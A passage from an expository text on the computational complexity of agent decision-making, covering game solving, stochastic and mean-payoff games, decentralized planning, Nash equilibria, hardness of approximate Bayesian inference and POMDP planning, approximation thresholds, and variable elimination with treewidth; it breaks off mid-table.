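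A position in this game takes very little space to write down, because it consists of a step number, a cell address and a few symbols, but finding the winner amounts to finding the result of 2ⁿ steps of computation. Larry Stockmeyer and Ashok Chandra built similar games in which players take turns changing the values of variables in a formula, and Fraenkel and Lichtenstein reproduced one of these with chess pieces on a large board. Because P and EXPTIME differ, no polynomial-time algorithm can play every position in these games perfectly, even if P = NP.

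J. M. Robson proved in 1983 that Go on an *n* × *n* board is also EXPTIME-complete under Japanese rules. The ko rule in Japanese Go forbids an immediate recapture that restores the previous position, but it allows longer cycles. Robson's proof doesn't apply to rules that forbid repeating any earlier position.

These results apply only to games that can last exponentially many moves. Othello games are too short, because every move fills a square, and Othello on *n* × *n* boards is PSPACE-complete. The 1981 theorem about chess leaves out the fifty-move rule, which ends games that make no progress. If a rule limits games to a polynomial number of moves, chess is PSPACE-complete too, and its intractability depends on the unproven conjecture that P ≠ PSPACE, as it does for planning over a limited number of steps.

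These theorems do not cover boards of fixed size, and people have worked out the result of perfect play from the starting position in some well-known games. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues announced in 2007 that checkers is a draw, after a calculation that had run with interruptions since 1989 on up to 200 computers at a time. Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, but the proof had to examine only about 10¹⁴ of them, helped by a database of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces. In 2023, Hiroki Takizawa used a computer cluster to show that Othello is also a draw, searching on the order of 10¹⁸ of its roughly 10²⁸ positions.

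In the game of Snaky, one player, Maker, tries to claim six squares of a grid in the shape of a snake while the other player tries to stop them. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results that an OpenAI model produced, reports the new result that Maker can win in 21 moves. Nobody has solved chess, which Shannon estimated to have about 10⁴³ positions.

### Games with every position listed

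If the input lists every position, a computer can solve a game like chess in time proportional to the number of positions and moves, by marking positions backward as above. Chance makes the problem harder, because the players may return to the same position many times with different random outcomes.

Suppose that a plaintiff and a defendant are in dispute over a sum of money. The plaintiff can accept 40% of it or press on. If the plaintiff presses on, the defendant can settle for 60% or go to a hearing. The court either awards 70% or sends both sides back to the start, with equal probability. Writing each position's value as a percentage of the sum,

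*V*(plaintiff) = max(40, *V*(defendant))

*V*(defendant) = min(60, *V*(hearing))

*V*(hearing) = ½ · 70 + ½ · *V*(plaintiff)

The defendant's best choice depends on what the plaintiff would do after a return to the start. If the plaintiff would then accept 40%, the hearing is worth 55%, so the defendant should risk it. If the plaintiff would press on again and get 60%, the hearing is worth 65%, so the defendant should settle. Pressing on is better for the plaintiff in either case, so the solution is a settlement at 60%.

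Anne Condon studied the standard version of this problem, the simple stochastic game. A token moves among listed positions, and depending on the position, one of two players or a coin flip determines the next move. One player tries to maximize the probability that the token reaches a target, and the other tries to minimize it. Without the minimizing player, the game is an MDP, which linear programming solves by making the values as small as the inequalities allow. At the minimizing player's positions, the inequalities are reversed and the values must be made as large as possible, so no single linear program of this kind finds all the values.

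Deciding whether a position in a simple stochastic game is worth at least a given value, such as 1/2, has long been known to be in both NP and co-NP, the class of problems whose "no" answers can be checked in polynomial time. Each player has an optimal strategy that picks one move for each position, regardless of how the token got there. Fixing such a strategy for the maximizing player leaves an MDP in which only the minimizing player has choices, and solving that MDP shows what the strategy guarantees. An optimal strategy for the minimizing player proves a "no" answer in the same way. If a problem in both classes were NP-complete, NP and co-NP would be equal, which most experts doubt, so simple stochastic games are unlikely to be as hard as 3-SAT.

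In a mean-payoff game, two players move a token along the arrows of a graph forever, and each arrow has a cost. One player tries to minimize the average cost per move and the other to maximize it. *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them* (Dorfman and Zwick, 2026) showed that an agent can know the value of every position and still not know how to play, because finding optimal strategies from the values is as hard as solving the game from scratch, up to polynomial factors. Knowing one player's optimal strategy doesn't in general help find the other's, because the other player's best response to it may do badly against different play. In a discounted MDP, by contrast, an agent can read the best action directly from the values.

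### The algorithms of 2026

For decades, the fastest known algorithms for simple stochastic games took time on the order of 2^√*n* for *n* positions, ignoring smaller factors in the exponent, which is subexponential but far above polynomial. Zwick (2026) was still refining the analysis of one such algorithm in July 2026, in *Improved subexponential analysis of the Random-Action-Removal algorithm for 2-player turn-based games*.

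On October 6, OpenAI released quasipolynomial algorithms for mean-payoff games with and without chance, as part of the collection announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. A quasipolynomial running time has an exponent that grows like a power of log *n*, so it eventually exceeds every polynomial but stays far below 2^√*n*. Known reductions extend the result to simple stochastic games.

Soleymani and Farina (2026), in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for $\ell_\infty$ Contractions*, reached a quasipolynomial bound at about the same time by a different method. They start from value iteration, which for a game replaces the guess at each position's value with the maximum, minimum or average of its neighbors' values. Value iteration is very slow if the discount factor is close to 1. Their algorithm instead keeps a range for each value and shortens every range by one eighth per round. To decide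 which end of each range it can safely move, it solves problems with at most half as many unknown values. The answers are reliable only when a true value is extremely close to one end, so the algorithm combines many of them by majority vote.

OpenAI's algorithms also use the fact that raising one guess never lowers another, which holds for games. Soleymani and Farina's method doesn't need this property, so it applies to other problems too, including approximating the values of games in which the players move simultaneously. Engineers use mean-payoff games and their relatives to check whether a system can meet its specification whatever its environment does.

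The quasipolynomial bounds are of little practical use. If the constants in Soleymani and Farina's bound are set to 1 for illustration, a game with 1,000 positions takes about 2⁹⁹⁰ steps, compared with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ for trying every strategy of a player with two moves at each position. The difference becomes large only in much bigger games, where neither computation is feasible.

In late November, Kalai listed a polynomial-time algorithm for zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information among the month's big news, alongside OpenAI's results on linear programming. The algorithm makes both simple stochastic games and mean-payoff games solvable in polynomial time, and therefore also the task of recovering strategies, which Dorfman and Zwick had related to mean-payoff games.

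The new algorithm doesn't help with chess. It runs in time polynomial in the number of positions, but the number of positions on an *n* × *n* board is exponential in the length of the input, which describes only one position. Chess involves no chance, so anyone with the full list of positions could already solve it by working backward from the end of the game. The obstacle is the length of the list, and the 1981 theorem shows that every algorithm takes exponential time on some positions.

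### Teams with different observations

Agents with the same goal can face an even harder problem than opponents do. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, 2002) studies teams whose members each receive their own observations and choose their own actions. The state and the shared reward depend on all the actions together. Examples include robots playing soccer and controllers in different parts of a power grid. Planning in this model, called a decentralized POMDP, is NEXP-complete even for two agents when the horizon is shorter than the number of states.

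Suppose two agents face the doors of the tiger problem and get the reward only if both open the correct door. Each listens once, privately. An agent that hears the tiger on the left is 85% sure the tiger is there, but only 74.5% sure that its partner heard the same, since 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745. It also has to know what its partner would do after each sound, and the partner's best response to a sound depends on the first agent's plan.

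A single agent can work out its best action after one history of observations without deciding what it would have done after a different one. With three actions, two observations and five steps, it has to consider 3⁵ × 2⁴ = 3,888 sequences of actions and observations. Two agents can't separate the cases, because each agent's action has to suit everything the other may have seen. They have to choose both policy trees together, and there are 3⁶² (about 4 × 10²⁹) pairs of five-step trees. A planner who knows the whole model and writes both plans in advance faces the same difficulty, since the agents will still have to act on separate observations.

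The hardness proof uses the NEXP-complete problem of tiling a square floor with a given corner tile and matching neighbors. A side of one million takes only 20 binary digits to write, but the floor has 10¹² squares. The reduction gives each agent the location of a random square, one bit at a time, and then asks which tile belongs there. The team loses points if:

- an agent names the wrong tile for the corner;
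- both agents have the same square but name different tiles;
- they have neighboring squares and name tiles that may not be neighbors.

Neither agent knows the other's square, so they can be sure of avoiding a penalty only if both answer from one valid tiling agreed on beforehand. Finding a perfect joint plan therefore means finding a tiling of the whole floor.

The list of states must stay short, so the states can't record both locations, which have 10²⁴ possible combinations. Bernstein and colleagues instead have the agents repeat their locations bit by bit after they answer. The state remembers one bit of each location, and the team loses points if an agent gets that bit wrong. Neither agent knows which of its bits the state remembers, so it has to repeat them all truthfully. The process can then compare the two locations as it receives the bits, without storing them.

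This limit is proven, because P and NEXP are known to differ. If EXPTIME and NEXP also differ, as most experts believe, even exponential time isn't enough in the worst case. The problem remains NEXP-complete when the two agents' observations together always reveal the full state. If such agents could pool their observations at every step, they would act as a single agent that sees the state, and a polynomial-time algorithm could find their best plan. The lack of communication alone therefore makes the problem provably intractable. Occasional communication helps only to a limited extent. Bernstein and colleagues describe an algorithm for agents that share information every *K* steps, but its state space grows doubly exponentially with *K*.

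### Finding a Nash equilibrium

Most agents are neither pure opponents nor teammates. Game theorists usually analyze their interactions using the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own.

Suppose a passenger can pay a $3 fare or dodge it, and the bus company can inspect tickets at a cost of $6. A dodger who meets an inspector pays $30. No pair of definite choices is stable. If the company always inspects, the passenger should pay, but then the company should stop inspecting, and then the passenger should dodge. If the company instead inspects with probability 1/10, dodging costs $3 on average, the same as the fare. If the passenger dodges with probability 1/5, an inspection brings in $6 on average, the same as its cost. At these probabilities, neither side can do better by changing its behavior.

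John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has such an equilibrium if the players may randomize. Finding one is harder than the example suggests. In a two-player game, if one knows which set of actions each player uses with positive probability, one can find the probabilities by solving linear equations and inequalities. But if each player has 100 actions, there are about 2²⁰⁰ possible pairs of sets. Linear programming avoids this search when the two players' interests are exactly opposed, but not in general.

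An equilibrium always exists, so asking whether there is one is trivial, and NP-completeness is the wrong measure of how hard it is to find one. Christos Papadimitriou defined the class PPAD for search problems of this kind. Its standard problem concerns a directed graph in which every node has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, so the graph consists of separate paths and loops. Given a node where a path starts, the task is to find another node where some path starts or ends. One must exist, because the path has to end somewhere. The input is a small circuit that computes each node's neighbors, but the graph has exponentially many nodes, so following the path from its start can take exponentially many steps.

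Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete. They built small games in which a player's probability of choosing an action represents a number, and the payoffs force one player's number to be, for example, the sum or product of two others. By joining such games, they made a large game carry out a calculation whose result feeds back into its own inputs. In equilibrium the inputs and outputs agree, and the calculation is designed so that this can happen only at the end of a path in the graph. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng then showed that two players are enough. (With three or more, the exact probabilities may be irrational, so the theorem asks for an extremely close approximation.)

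PPAD-completeness is weaker evidence of hardness than NP-completeness. If P = NP, every problem in PPAD is easy, but PPAD could be easy even if P ≠ NP. Simple stochastic games are also in PPAD, and a polynomial-time algorithm for them was found after decades without one. Nobody had proved them PPAD-complete, so this algorithm does not show that the rest of the class is easy. A fast algorithm for Nash equilibria would, because every problem in PPAD can be reduced to finding one. Some related problems are NP-hard, such as finding the equilibrium with the highest total payoff, which would be useful to players who can coordinate.

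The result limits an agent that has to work out the other players' behavior from the assumption that everyone, itself included, responds perfectly to everyone else. An agent that already has a model of the other players can easily choose a best response in a game whose payoffs are listed explicitly. For example, a passenger who knows how often the company inspects only has to compare two costs.

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, collects results showing that players can't in general reach an equilibrium by adjusting to each other over many rounds if each player's way of learning ignores the others' payoffs. Some learning methods reach a weaker kind of equilibrium, in which the players' choices may be correlated, as when drivers at a crossing follow a traffic light. In a correlated equilibrium, no driver gains by ignoring the light after seeing its color.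 These conditions are linear in the probabilities of the joint choices, so linear programming finds such an equilibrium in polynomial time when the game's payoffs are all listed. Garrido-Merchán notes that the usual learning methods guarantee only a coarser version, in which no driver gains by committing to ignore the light before seeing it, though a driver might still gain by ignoring a particular color.

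## Whether near-optimal answers are easier

Most of the hardness results so far concern exact answers, such as the exact probability or the shortest plan, but approximate answers are usually good enough for agents. A buyer who puts the probability that a house needs new wiring at 6% instead of 5% will probably make the same offer. For some problems, near-optimal answers are easy to compute, so the hardness results rule out perfect optimizers but allow agents that do almost as well. For other problems, even a weak approximation guarantee is as hard to achieve as an exact answer.

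### Absolute and relative error

An estimate has an absolute error of at most ε if it is within ε of the true value, and a relative error of at most ε if it is within a fraction ε of the true value. Suppose a levee fails in a given year with probability 1/10,000. An estimate of zero has an absolute error of 0.0001 but a relative error of 100%. That is good enough for a $1 bet. But if a failure would destroy $2 billion of property, the expected loss is $200,000 a year, and a town that relies on this estimate will wrongly refuse to pay $100,000 a year to prevent a failure.

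Cooper's reduction also shows that estimating a probability with a guaranteed bound on relative error is NP-hard. The reduction solves 3-SAT by checking whether a probability in the network is zero, and an estimate with a relative error below 100% is zero exactly when the true probability is zero. Guaranteeing a bound on absolute error is much easier, as long as the agent has no evidence to take into account.

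### Sampling from a network

A computer can draw a random state from a Bayesian network by going through the variables, parents before children, and picking each value at random from the table row that matches the parents' values. The share of samples in which an event occurs is an estimate of its probability. By a standard bound, Hoeffding's inequality, the absolute error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of samples is at least

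*N* = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Estimating a probability to within 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 18,400 samples. This number is the same whether the network has three variables or three million, although each sample takes longer in a larger network. Computing the exact probability can be as hard as counting all the satisfying assignments of a formula, yet a computer can estimate it to two decimal places in a few seconds. Each further decimal place multiplies the number of samples by 100.

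The simplest way to use evidence is to discard every sample that contradicts it. A buyer who sees the lights flicker keeps 59% of the samples. A doctor with the results of 30 yes-or-no tests keeps only about one in a billion if all combinations of results are equally likely, and so needs about 2 × 10¹³ samples to keep 18,400. This can happen even when the patient's results are ordinary, because every sufficiently detailed record is improbable. If the evidence has probability zero, no number of samples is enough, and Dagum and Chavez (1993) note in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks* that it is NP-hard even to tell whether the required number is finite.

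### Why evidence makes approximation hard

Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximating a conditional probability in a Bayesian network is NP-hard for any fixed absolute error below 1/2. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee such an error in every case. An error of 1/2 is trivial to guarantee, because the answer 1/2 is never further than that from the true probability.

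The hardness follows from Cooper's network. Setting *Y* = true as the evidence leaves only satisfying assignments possible. The first step is to estimate the probability that *x*₁ is true given this evidence. If the estimate is at least 1/2, the actual probability is above zero, so some satisfying assignment makes *x*₁ true. If the estimate is below 1/2, the actual probability is below 1, so some satisfying assignment makes *x*₁ false. That value is substituted into the formula, and the process is repeated for *x*₂ and the remaining variables. After *n* estimates this gives a complete assignment, which is easy to check and satisfies the formula if any assignment does.

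In the formula (*x*₁ or *x*₂) and (not *x*₁ or *x*₃), half of the satisfying assignments make *x*₁ true. An estimator with an error of up to 0.4 may therefore return anything from 0.1 to 0.9 for the probability that *x*₁ is true, but either value of *x*₁ can be extended to a satisfying assignment. If the procedure makes *x*₁ true, *x*₃ must be true. The probability that *x*₃ is true is then 1, so the estimate is at least 0.6 and the procedure correctly makes *x*₃ true.

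The same argument applies to decisions. Suppose an agent that has seen *Y* = true can pay 50 cents for a ticket that is worth $1 if *x*₁ is true. The worst mistakes are to buy when *x*₁ is certainly false and to refuse when it is certainly true, and each costs 50 cents. Anyone could find a satisfying assignment by watching the purchases of an agent that never made these mistakes. So unless P = NP, every polynomial-time agent makes one of these mistakes on some such ticket.

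Drawing hypotheses at random, each as often as the evidence warrants, is no easier in the worst case than estimating their probabilities, because averaging the draws would give that estimate. However, *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* points out that, under reasonable assumptions, a computer can sample efficiently from some distributions whose exact probabilities it can't compute efficiently.

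### Networks without extreme probabilities

Likelihood weighting uses evidence without discarding samples. It fixes each observed variable at its observed value, samples the others, and weights each sample by the probability of the observations given their parents. In the house example, 30% of the samples have new wiring and a weight of 0.1, and 70% have old wiring and a weight of 0.8. New wiring therefore gets 0.03 of a total weight of 0.59, which is again about 5%.

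In Cooper's network this fails, because the evidence *Y* = true has probability zero under almost every sample. *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference* (Dagum and Luby, 1997) confirms that approximation is NP-hard even with one observed variable if the tables may contain probabilities arbitrarily close to zero. It also proves that a variant of likelihood weighting is fast on networks without such extreme probabilities. A second version of the algorithm uses no random numbers and runs in subexponential time, 2^((log *n*)^*d*), where *d* grows with the depth of the network.

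The guarantee can't hold for unlimited evidence, because many weak observations can replace one certain one. Suppose a 3-SAT formula has 100 variables and 400 clauses, and each clause has 100 noisy detectors. Each detector fires with probability 0.9 if its clause is true and 0.1 if it is false. If all 40,000 detectors fire, each false clause divides an assignment's weight by 9¹⁰⁰. There are only 2¹⁰⁰ assignments, so nearly all the probability falls on satisfying assignments if there are any. Approximate inference would then solve 3-SAT again, although no table entry is below 0.1.

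The positive result for probabilities does not carry over to explanations. Abdelbar, Hedetniemi and Hedetniemi, in *Complexity of approximating MAPs for belief networks with bounded probabilities*, showed that finding or approximating the most probable explanation remains NP-hard when all probabilities are bounded away from zero. A bound on absolute error is not useful here, because with hundreds of uncertain variables even the best complete explanation may have a probability close to zero. An impossible explanation can then be within any reasonable absolute error of the best one.

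Extreme probabilities can also make inference easier. *Average-Case Analysis of a Search Algorithm for Estimating Prior and Posterior Probabilities* (Poole 1993) presents an algorithm that searches for probable states and can be stopped at any time to give an estimate with a bound on its error. It works best when most probabilities are close to 0 or 1, as they are in machines that usually work. If a machine has 100 parts that each fail independently with probability 0.001, the state without faults has probability 0.905 and the 100 states with a single fault have a total probability of 0.091. An agent that looks at these 101 states out of 2¹⁰⁰ has covered 99.5% of the probability. If any fault would stop the machine and it has broken down, there is a 95% chance that it has only one fault.

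### Near-optimal plans when the state is hidden

For agents that see only part of the state, the reductions in the section on hidden states left room for good approximations, because the values of true and false formulas could be almost equal. Lusena and colleagues closed much of this gap. They ask for an algorithm that always achieves some fixed fraction of the best possible reward, when rewards are never negative. The fraction can be as small as 1%. With a horizon no longer than the number of states, a polynomial-time algorithm would have these consequences:

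| What the policy can use | Guarantee | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing but the time | A fixed fraction of the best reward | P = NP |
| The latest observation | A fixed fraction of the best reward | P = NP |
| The latest observation | At least the average over all such policies | P = NP |
| The whole history | An estimate of the best reward, correct up to a fixed fraction | P = PSPACE |

In the earlier game with a hidden clause, if the formula has 50 clauses and no satisfying assignment, an agent that observes nothing can still win with probability up to 49/50. Lusena and colleagues widen the narrow gap between this and certain success by making the agent play 50² = 2,500 times in a row and giving a reward of 1 only if it wins every time. The agent can get this reward for certain by repeating a satisfying assignment if one exists, but otherwise its chance of getting it is at most (49/50)²⁵⁰⁰,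 or about 10⁻²². Finding a plan that gets even 1% of the best expected reward would therefore settle whether the formula has a satisfying assignment.

When the agent can see and respond to the results of coin tosses, the proof starts from a theorem of Adi Shamir, which turns any problem in PSPACE into a game against chance that the agent can win either almost always or almost never. The agent must then repeat its choices while the process checks the formula. The process keeps a hidden record of one variable, and an agent that contradicts itself on that variable earns nothing from then on. Over many rounds, this penalty makes lying unprofitable. With 100 variables and 10,000 rounds, the best total is at least 9,990 if the winning probability is above 1 − 2⁻¹⁰, and at most 210 if it is below 2⁻¹⁰.

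Accepting an answer within a fixed amount of the best doesn't make the problem easier when rewards have no fixed ceiling. If an algorithm always came within $1 of the best total, multiplying every reward by a million before running it would reduce its error to at most a millionth of a dollar in the original units. For agents that see the state, Lusena and colleagues prove that achieving such a guarantee is EXPTIME-hard when features describe the states, which rules out a polynomial-time algorithm without relying on any unproven conjecture. But their proof uses rewards so large that writing them down would take more than polynomial space, so it has little bearing on agents with rewards of ordinary size.

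Discounting weakens the other results in a similar way. The 2,500 games, with 20 variables each, take 52,500 steps in total, and with γ = 0.95 the final prize has to be about 10¹¹⁶⁹ times larger to make up for the delay. An agent with a fixed discount factor and bounded rewards never encounters a prize that large. It can stop planning at a fixed horizon and lose little, as the section on hidden states showed. Lusena and colleagues stress that they rule out only a guarantee for all cases, and that existing algorithms are both fast and close to optimal on many POMDPs.

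*What Makes Some POMDP Problems Easy to Approximate?*, by Hsu, Lee and Rong, offers one reason for this success. It shows that an approximate solution takes time polynomial in a covering number, the number of small regions needed to cover a set of beliefs. In the tiger problem, a belief is a number between 0 and 1, so ten intervals of width 0.1 cover every belief. With hundreds of hidden states, the covering number can be extremely large, but it stays small if the agent can reach only a few kinds of belief.

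### Planning with a simulator

The strongest case for near-optimal planning comes from agents that see the state. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, assume that the agent has a simulator, which takes a state and an action and returns a reward and a random next state. Their algorithm chooses one action at a time:

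1. From the current state, it simulates each of the *k* actions *C* times.
2. It does the same from every state that comes up, down to a depth of *H* steps, and gives the states at the bottom a value of zero.
3. Working back up, it estimates each action's value as its reward plus γ times the average value of its *C* sampled successors, and each state's value as the largest of these.
4. It takes the action with the largest estimate at the top.

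This takes about (*kC*)ᴴ simulations, regardless of the number of states. A few samples may miss most of the states an action could lead to, but they give a good estimate of the average value, which is all the Bellman equation requires.

For a fixed discount factor, a fixed ceiling on rewards and a fixed absolute error, the algorithm therefore runs in polynomial time even if *n* features describe 2ⁿ states. This is consistent with the earlier EXPTIME-completeness result for such problems, because the proof of that result relies on exponentially long plans.

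The guarantee still requires too much computation to be useful in practice. The landlord, for example, has two actions, a discount factor of 0.5 and rewards of at most $10,000 a year, and wants to be within $1,000 of the best total value. The formulas in the proof require a depth of 9 and about 27 million samples per action, or about 10⁷⁰ simulations, for a two-state problem that can be solved by hand. Kearns and colleagues describe a scheme that reduces the running time to its square root by sampling less at deeper levels, but this still requires about 10³⁵ simulations. A planner can use far fewer samples if it gives up the guarantee. It can also merge repeated states, or replace the zeros at the bottom of the search tree with estimates of the states' values, as chess programs do.

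No algorithm that relies on the simulator alone can avoid a number of simulator calls that grows exponentially with the horizon *H*. Kearns and colleagues prove this with a maze where each step goes left or right and one exit, chosen at random, has a reward. A planner learns nothing about where the reward is until a simulated path reaches it, so it has to try a large share of the 2ᴴ exits. With γ = 0.95 and an error of a tenth of the reward, *H* is about 45, which gives about 35 trillion exits. This lower bound doesn't depend on any unproven conjecture, but it doesn't apply to an agent that can read a description of the maze and work out where the reward is.

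An agent can also settle for less by considering only some strategies. *Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories*, by Kearns, Mansour and Ng, studies how much simulation it takes to choose a nearly best strategy from a restricted class, even when the state is hidden. If the class is simple enough, the amount doesn't depend on the number of states. But the agent must still search the class. With 30 possible observations and two actions, 2³⁰ strategies respond only to the latest observation, and finding a good one among them can be NP-hard, as the table above shows.

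### Approximation thresholds

Many optimization problems have a threshold of quality that a polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee, and guaranteeing anything better is NP-hard. One example is minimum vertex cover, the museum's problem of guarding every corridor with as few guards as possible. The simple procedure described earlier never uses more than twice the minimum number of guards.

Richard Karp showed in 1972 that finding a minimum vertex cover is NP-hard, as the Simons Foundation's *Approximately Hard* recounts. For decades nobody knew whether an efficient algorithm could guarantee a cover at most 1.5 times the minimum size. In 2005, Dinur and Safra's *On the hardness of approximating vertex cover* proved that guaranteeing a factor of 1.3606 is NP-hard. By August 2026, according to *Vertex Cover between √2 and 2*, the proven limit had risen only to the square root of 2 (about 1.414).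 The best algorithm guaranteed a factor slightly below 2, by an amount that shrinks to zero as the network grows.

The *OpenAI Math Collection*, released in October 2026, closed the gap with a proof that guaranteeing a solution within any fixed factor below two of the optimum is NP-hard. The simple procedure posts at most twice as many guards as a museum needs, and unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee at most 1.99 times as many for every museum.

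Another threshold concerns Max-Cut. Suppose a school wants to split its pupils into two teams so that as many pairs of rivals as possible are on opposite teams. Tossing a coin for each pupil separates half the rival pairs on average. Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a better method in 1995. It replaces each yes-or-no choice with a vector, solves the resulting easier problem by semidefinite programming, and turns the vectors back into choices. On average, it separates at least 87.8% as many rival pairs as the best possible split. The OpenAI collection proves that guaranteeing any fixed fraction above theirs is NP-hard.

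### The Unique Games theorem

Complexity theorists had expected these thresholds because of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. In a unique game, each variable takes one of a fixed number of values, and each constraint links two variables so that either one's value determines the other's. An example is setting clocks from a list of reported differences, such as "clock 2 is three hours ahead of clock 1". If all the reports are correct, you can set one clock to any hour and work out the rest. If a few reports are wrong, this method can spread the errors to most of the clocks.

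Khot conjectured that when a few constraints must fail, even a very poor solution is hard to find. The OpenAI collection states this as a theorem. For any small ε and δ, if the variables can take enough values, it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which some assignment satisfies at least a fraction 1 − ε of the constraints from games in which no assignment satisfies more than a fraction δ. For example, if a polynomial-time algorithm could always distinguish games in which at least 99% of the constraints can be satisfied from games in which at most 1% can, then P would equal NP.

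The proof has a machine-checked version in the proof language Lean. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, identifies the proof's central new device as a way of encoding values that tolerates a certain kind of noise in honest encodings and exposes dishonest ones. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that the theorem makes it NP-hard to do even slightly better than semidefinite programming on a series of problems. The results on vertex cover and Max-Cut also have direct proofs that don't use the theorem.

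Other researchers' results that assumed the Unique Games conjecture now require only P ≠ NP. *Min-CSPs on Complete Instances III* (2026) studies problems in which every group of variables of a given size has a constraint and the aim is to violate as few constraints as possible. How well the minimum can be approximated depends on what the paper calls the width of the constraints. For widths 1 and 2, a quasipolynomial-time algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the minimum. For width 3, the Unique Games theorem implies that approximation within any constant factor is NP-hard, except for trivial constraints. For width 4 and above, approximation is NP-hard even within some factors that grow as a power of the number of variables.

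### Approximation and Bayesian models of the mind

Cognitive scientists often model perception, language learning and decision-making as Bayesian inference. Critics object that exact inference is intractable, and modelers commonly reply that the brain only approximates it. *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* (Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, 2011) argues that this reply is insufficient. Its example is finding the most probable explanation of some observations. It cites proofs that it is NP-hard to find an explanation whose probability is close to the maximum, and also to find one whose probability given the evidence is at least *q*, for any *q* between 0 and 1.

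Kwisthout and colleagues argue that the approximation algorithms modelers can cite run fast and perform well only on some inputs, while the models are meant to cover all inputs. A modeler should therefore say which restrictions on the inputs make the computation feasible. For example, the most probable explanation is easy to find exactly in networks of low treewidth, so an agent that faces only such networks doesn't need to approximate.

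This argument is correct about guarantees for all inputs, but it leaves open whether brains and machines ever encounter the hard inputs. Kwisthout and colleagues themselves think it likely that minds use inexact algorithms and that suitable restrictions can make Bayesian models tractable. The remaining disagreement is about who has to show that the restrictions hold. A fast program that performs well on realistic inputs is some evidence that they do.

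Approximation alone doesn't make inference tractable, but it can let an agent handle more cases because it may need weaker restrictions than exact inference does. In the machine with 100 reliable parts, 101 states are enough for a good estimate, however complex the network linking faults to symptoms, while an exact answer may have to take account of all 2¹⁰⁰ states. Kwisthout (2016), in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, notes that researchers know well which restrictions make exact inference tractable but know less about which ones make approximate inference tractable.

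### What counts as good enough

Kwisthout (2015) observes that much depends on what it means for an algorithm to approximate a problem. Computer scientists usually mean that the value of its answer is within some bound of the best value. An explanation of why a machine failed can meet this standard and still be wrong about every part of the machine, if two very different faults are almost equally probable. This is harmless if an agent is only betting on the explanation, but it could lead an agent making repairs to replace the wrong part.

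Relative guarantees also depend on what one counts. Suppose a school has 1,000 pairs of rivals and the best split separates 990 of them. A split that separates 870 achieves 88% of the maximum but leaves 130 pairs together, 13 times the minimum of 10. The same split is best by both measures, but the OpenAI collection proves that coming within any constant factor of the minimum is NP-hard.

Expected utility theory doesn't determine how to measure closeness to the optimum. Adding 900 to every utility leaves a perfect optimizer's choices unchanged, but it turns 10 out of 100 into 910 out of 1,000. Multiplying every utility by a positive constant also leaves those choices unchanged, so an absolute error of 0.1 is meaningless unless the stakes are known. A more meaningful standard is the loss as a share of the difference between the best and worst possible outcomes. By this standard, betting on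 an event is easy without evidence but can be NP-hard with it. Planning with a simulator is easy in the formal sense if the agent discounts at a fixed rate, while the 2,500 blind games are hard.

Simon's satisficing agent uses a level of aspiration instead of a distance from the optimum. A fixed level can be as hard to reach as the optimum, as when the agent must find an explanation with probability at least *q*. The agent would always finish if it lowered its level whenever a search took too long, but then "good enough" would mean only "the best it found in time", a standard that even a very bad agent meets. Showing that intractability doesn't matter requires a standard that some agents could fail and a range of cases in which the agent has to meet it. The range matters because worst-case theorems don't rule out a bookmaker who does very well overall but loses heavily on one formula in a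 billion.

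## Problem structure that makes exact answers feasible

Hardness proofs use unusual instances. Cooper's network consists of fair coins and tables of zeros and ones, and its links depend on a formula. In the hidden-clause game, the agent can learn nothing about the clause from its observations. A problem without these features may be easy. The pattern of links matters most for inference, while the amount of information from the sensors matters most for planning with hidden states.

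### Variable elimination

Suppose each of 100 successive years is wet or dry and depends only on the year before. The first year is wet with probability 0.5. Each later year is wet with probability 0.7 if the year before was wet and 0.4 if it was dry. A joint table over all the years would have 2¹⁰⁰ entries, about 10³⁰. A Bayesian network needs two numbers for the first year and four for each later one, 398 in total.

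Variable elimination computes the probability that the last year is wet by removing the other years one at a time:

1. Pick a variable and collect every table that mentions it.
2. Multiply these tables into a single table over all the variables they mention.
3. Add together the entries that differ only in the picked variable, which leaves a table without it.
4. Put this table back with the others and pick the next variable.

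Removing year 1 gives a probability of 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55 that year 2 is wet. Removing year 2 then gives a probability of 0.55 × 0.7 + 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.565 that year 3 is wet. Each step takes four multiplications, so all 99 steps take 396. Evidence shortens the calculation because the algorithm deletes the entries it rules out, such as those for a wet year 40 if records show that year 40 was dry.

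The order in which variables are removed can greatly affect the size of the tables. Take a disease with 100 possible symptoms, each of which depends only on the disease. Removing the disease first means multiplying 100 tables into one with 2¹⁰¹ entries, while removing the symptoms first keeps every table to at most four entries.

### Treewidth

The time and memory that elimination needs depend on the network's graph, ignoring the directions of the arrows and adding a link between any two variables that are parents of the same variable. Removing a variable links all its remaining neighbors to each other, because the new table includes all of them. If all the variables are yes-or-no, removing one with *k* neighbors requires a table with 2ᵏ⁺¹ entries. The treewidth is the largest *k* that occurs when the algorithm removes the variables in the best possible order.

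A chain has a treewidth of 1. A 10 × 10 grid where each variable depends on the one above it and the one to its left has a treewidth of 10, and removing its variables row by row always leaves a frontier of about ten variables.

| Network | Variables | Numbers in its tables | Treewidth | Entries in the largest table during elimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 100 | 398 | 1 | 4 |
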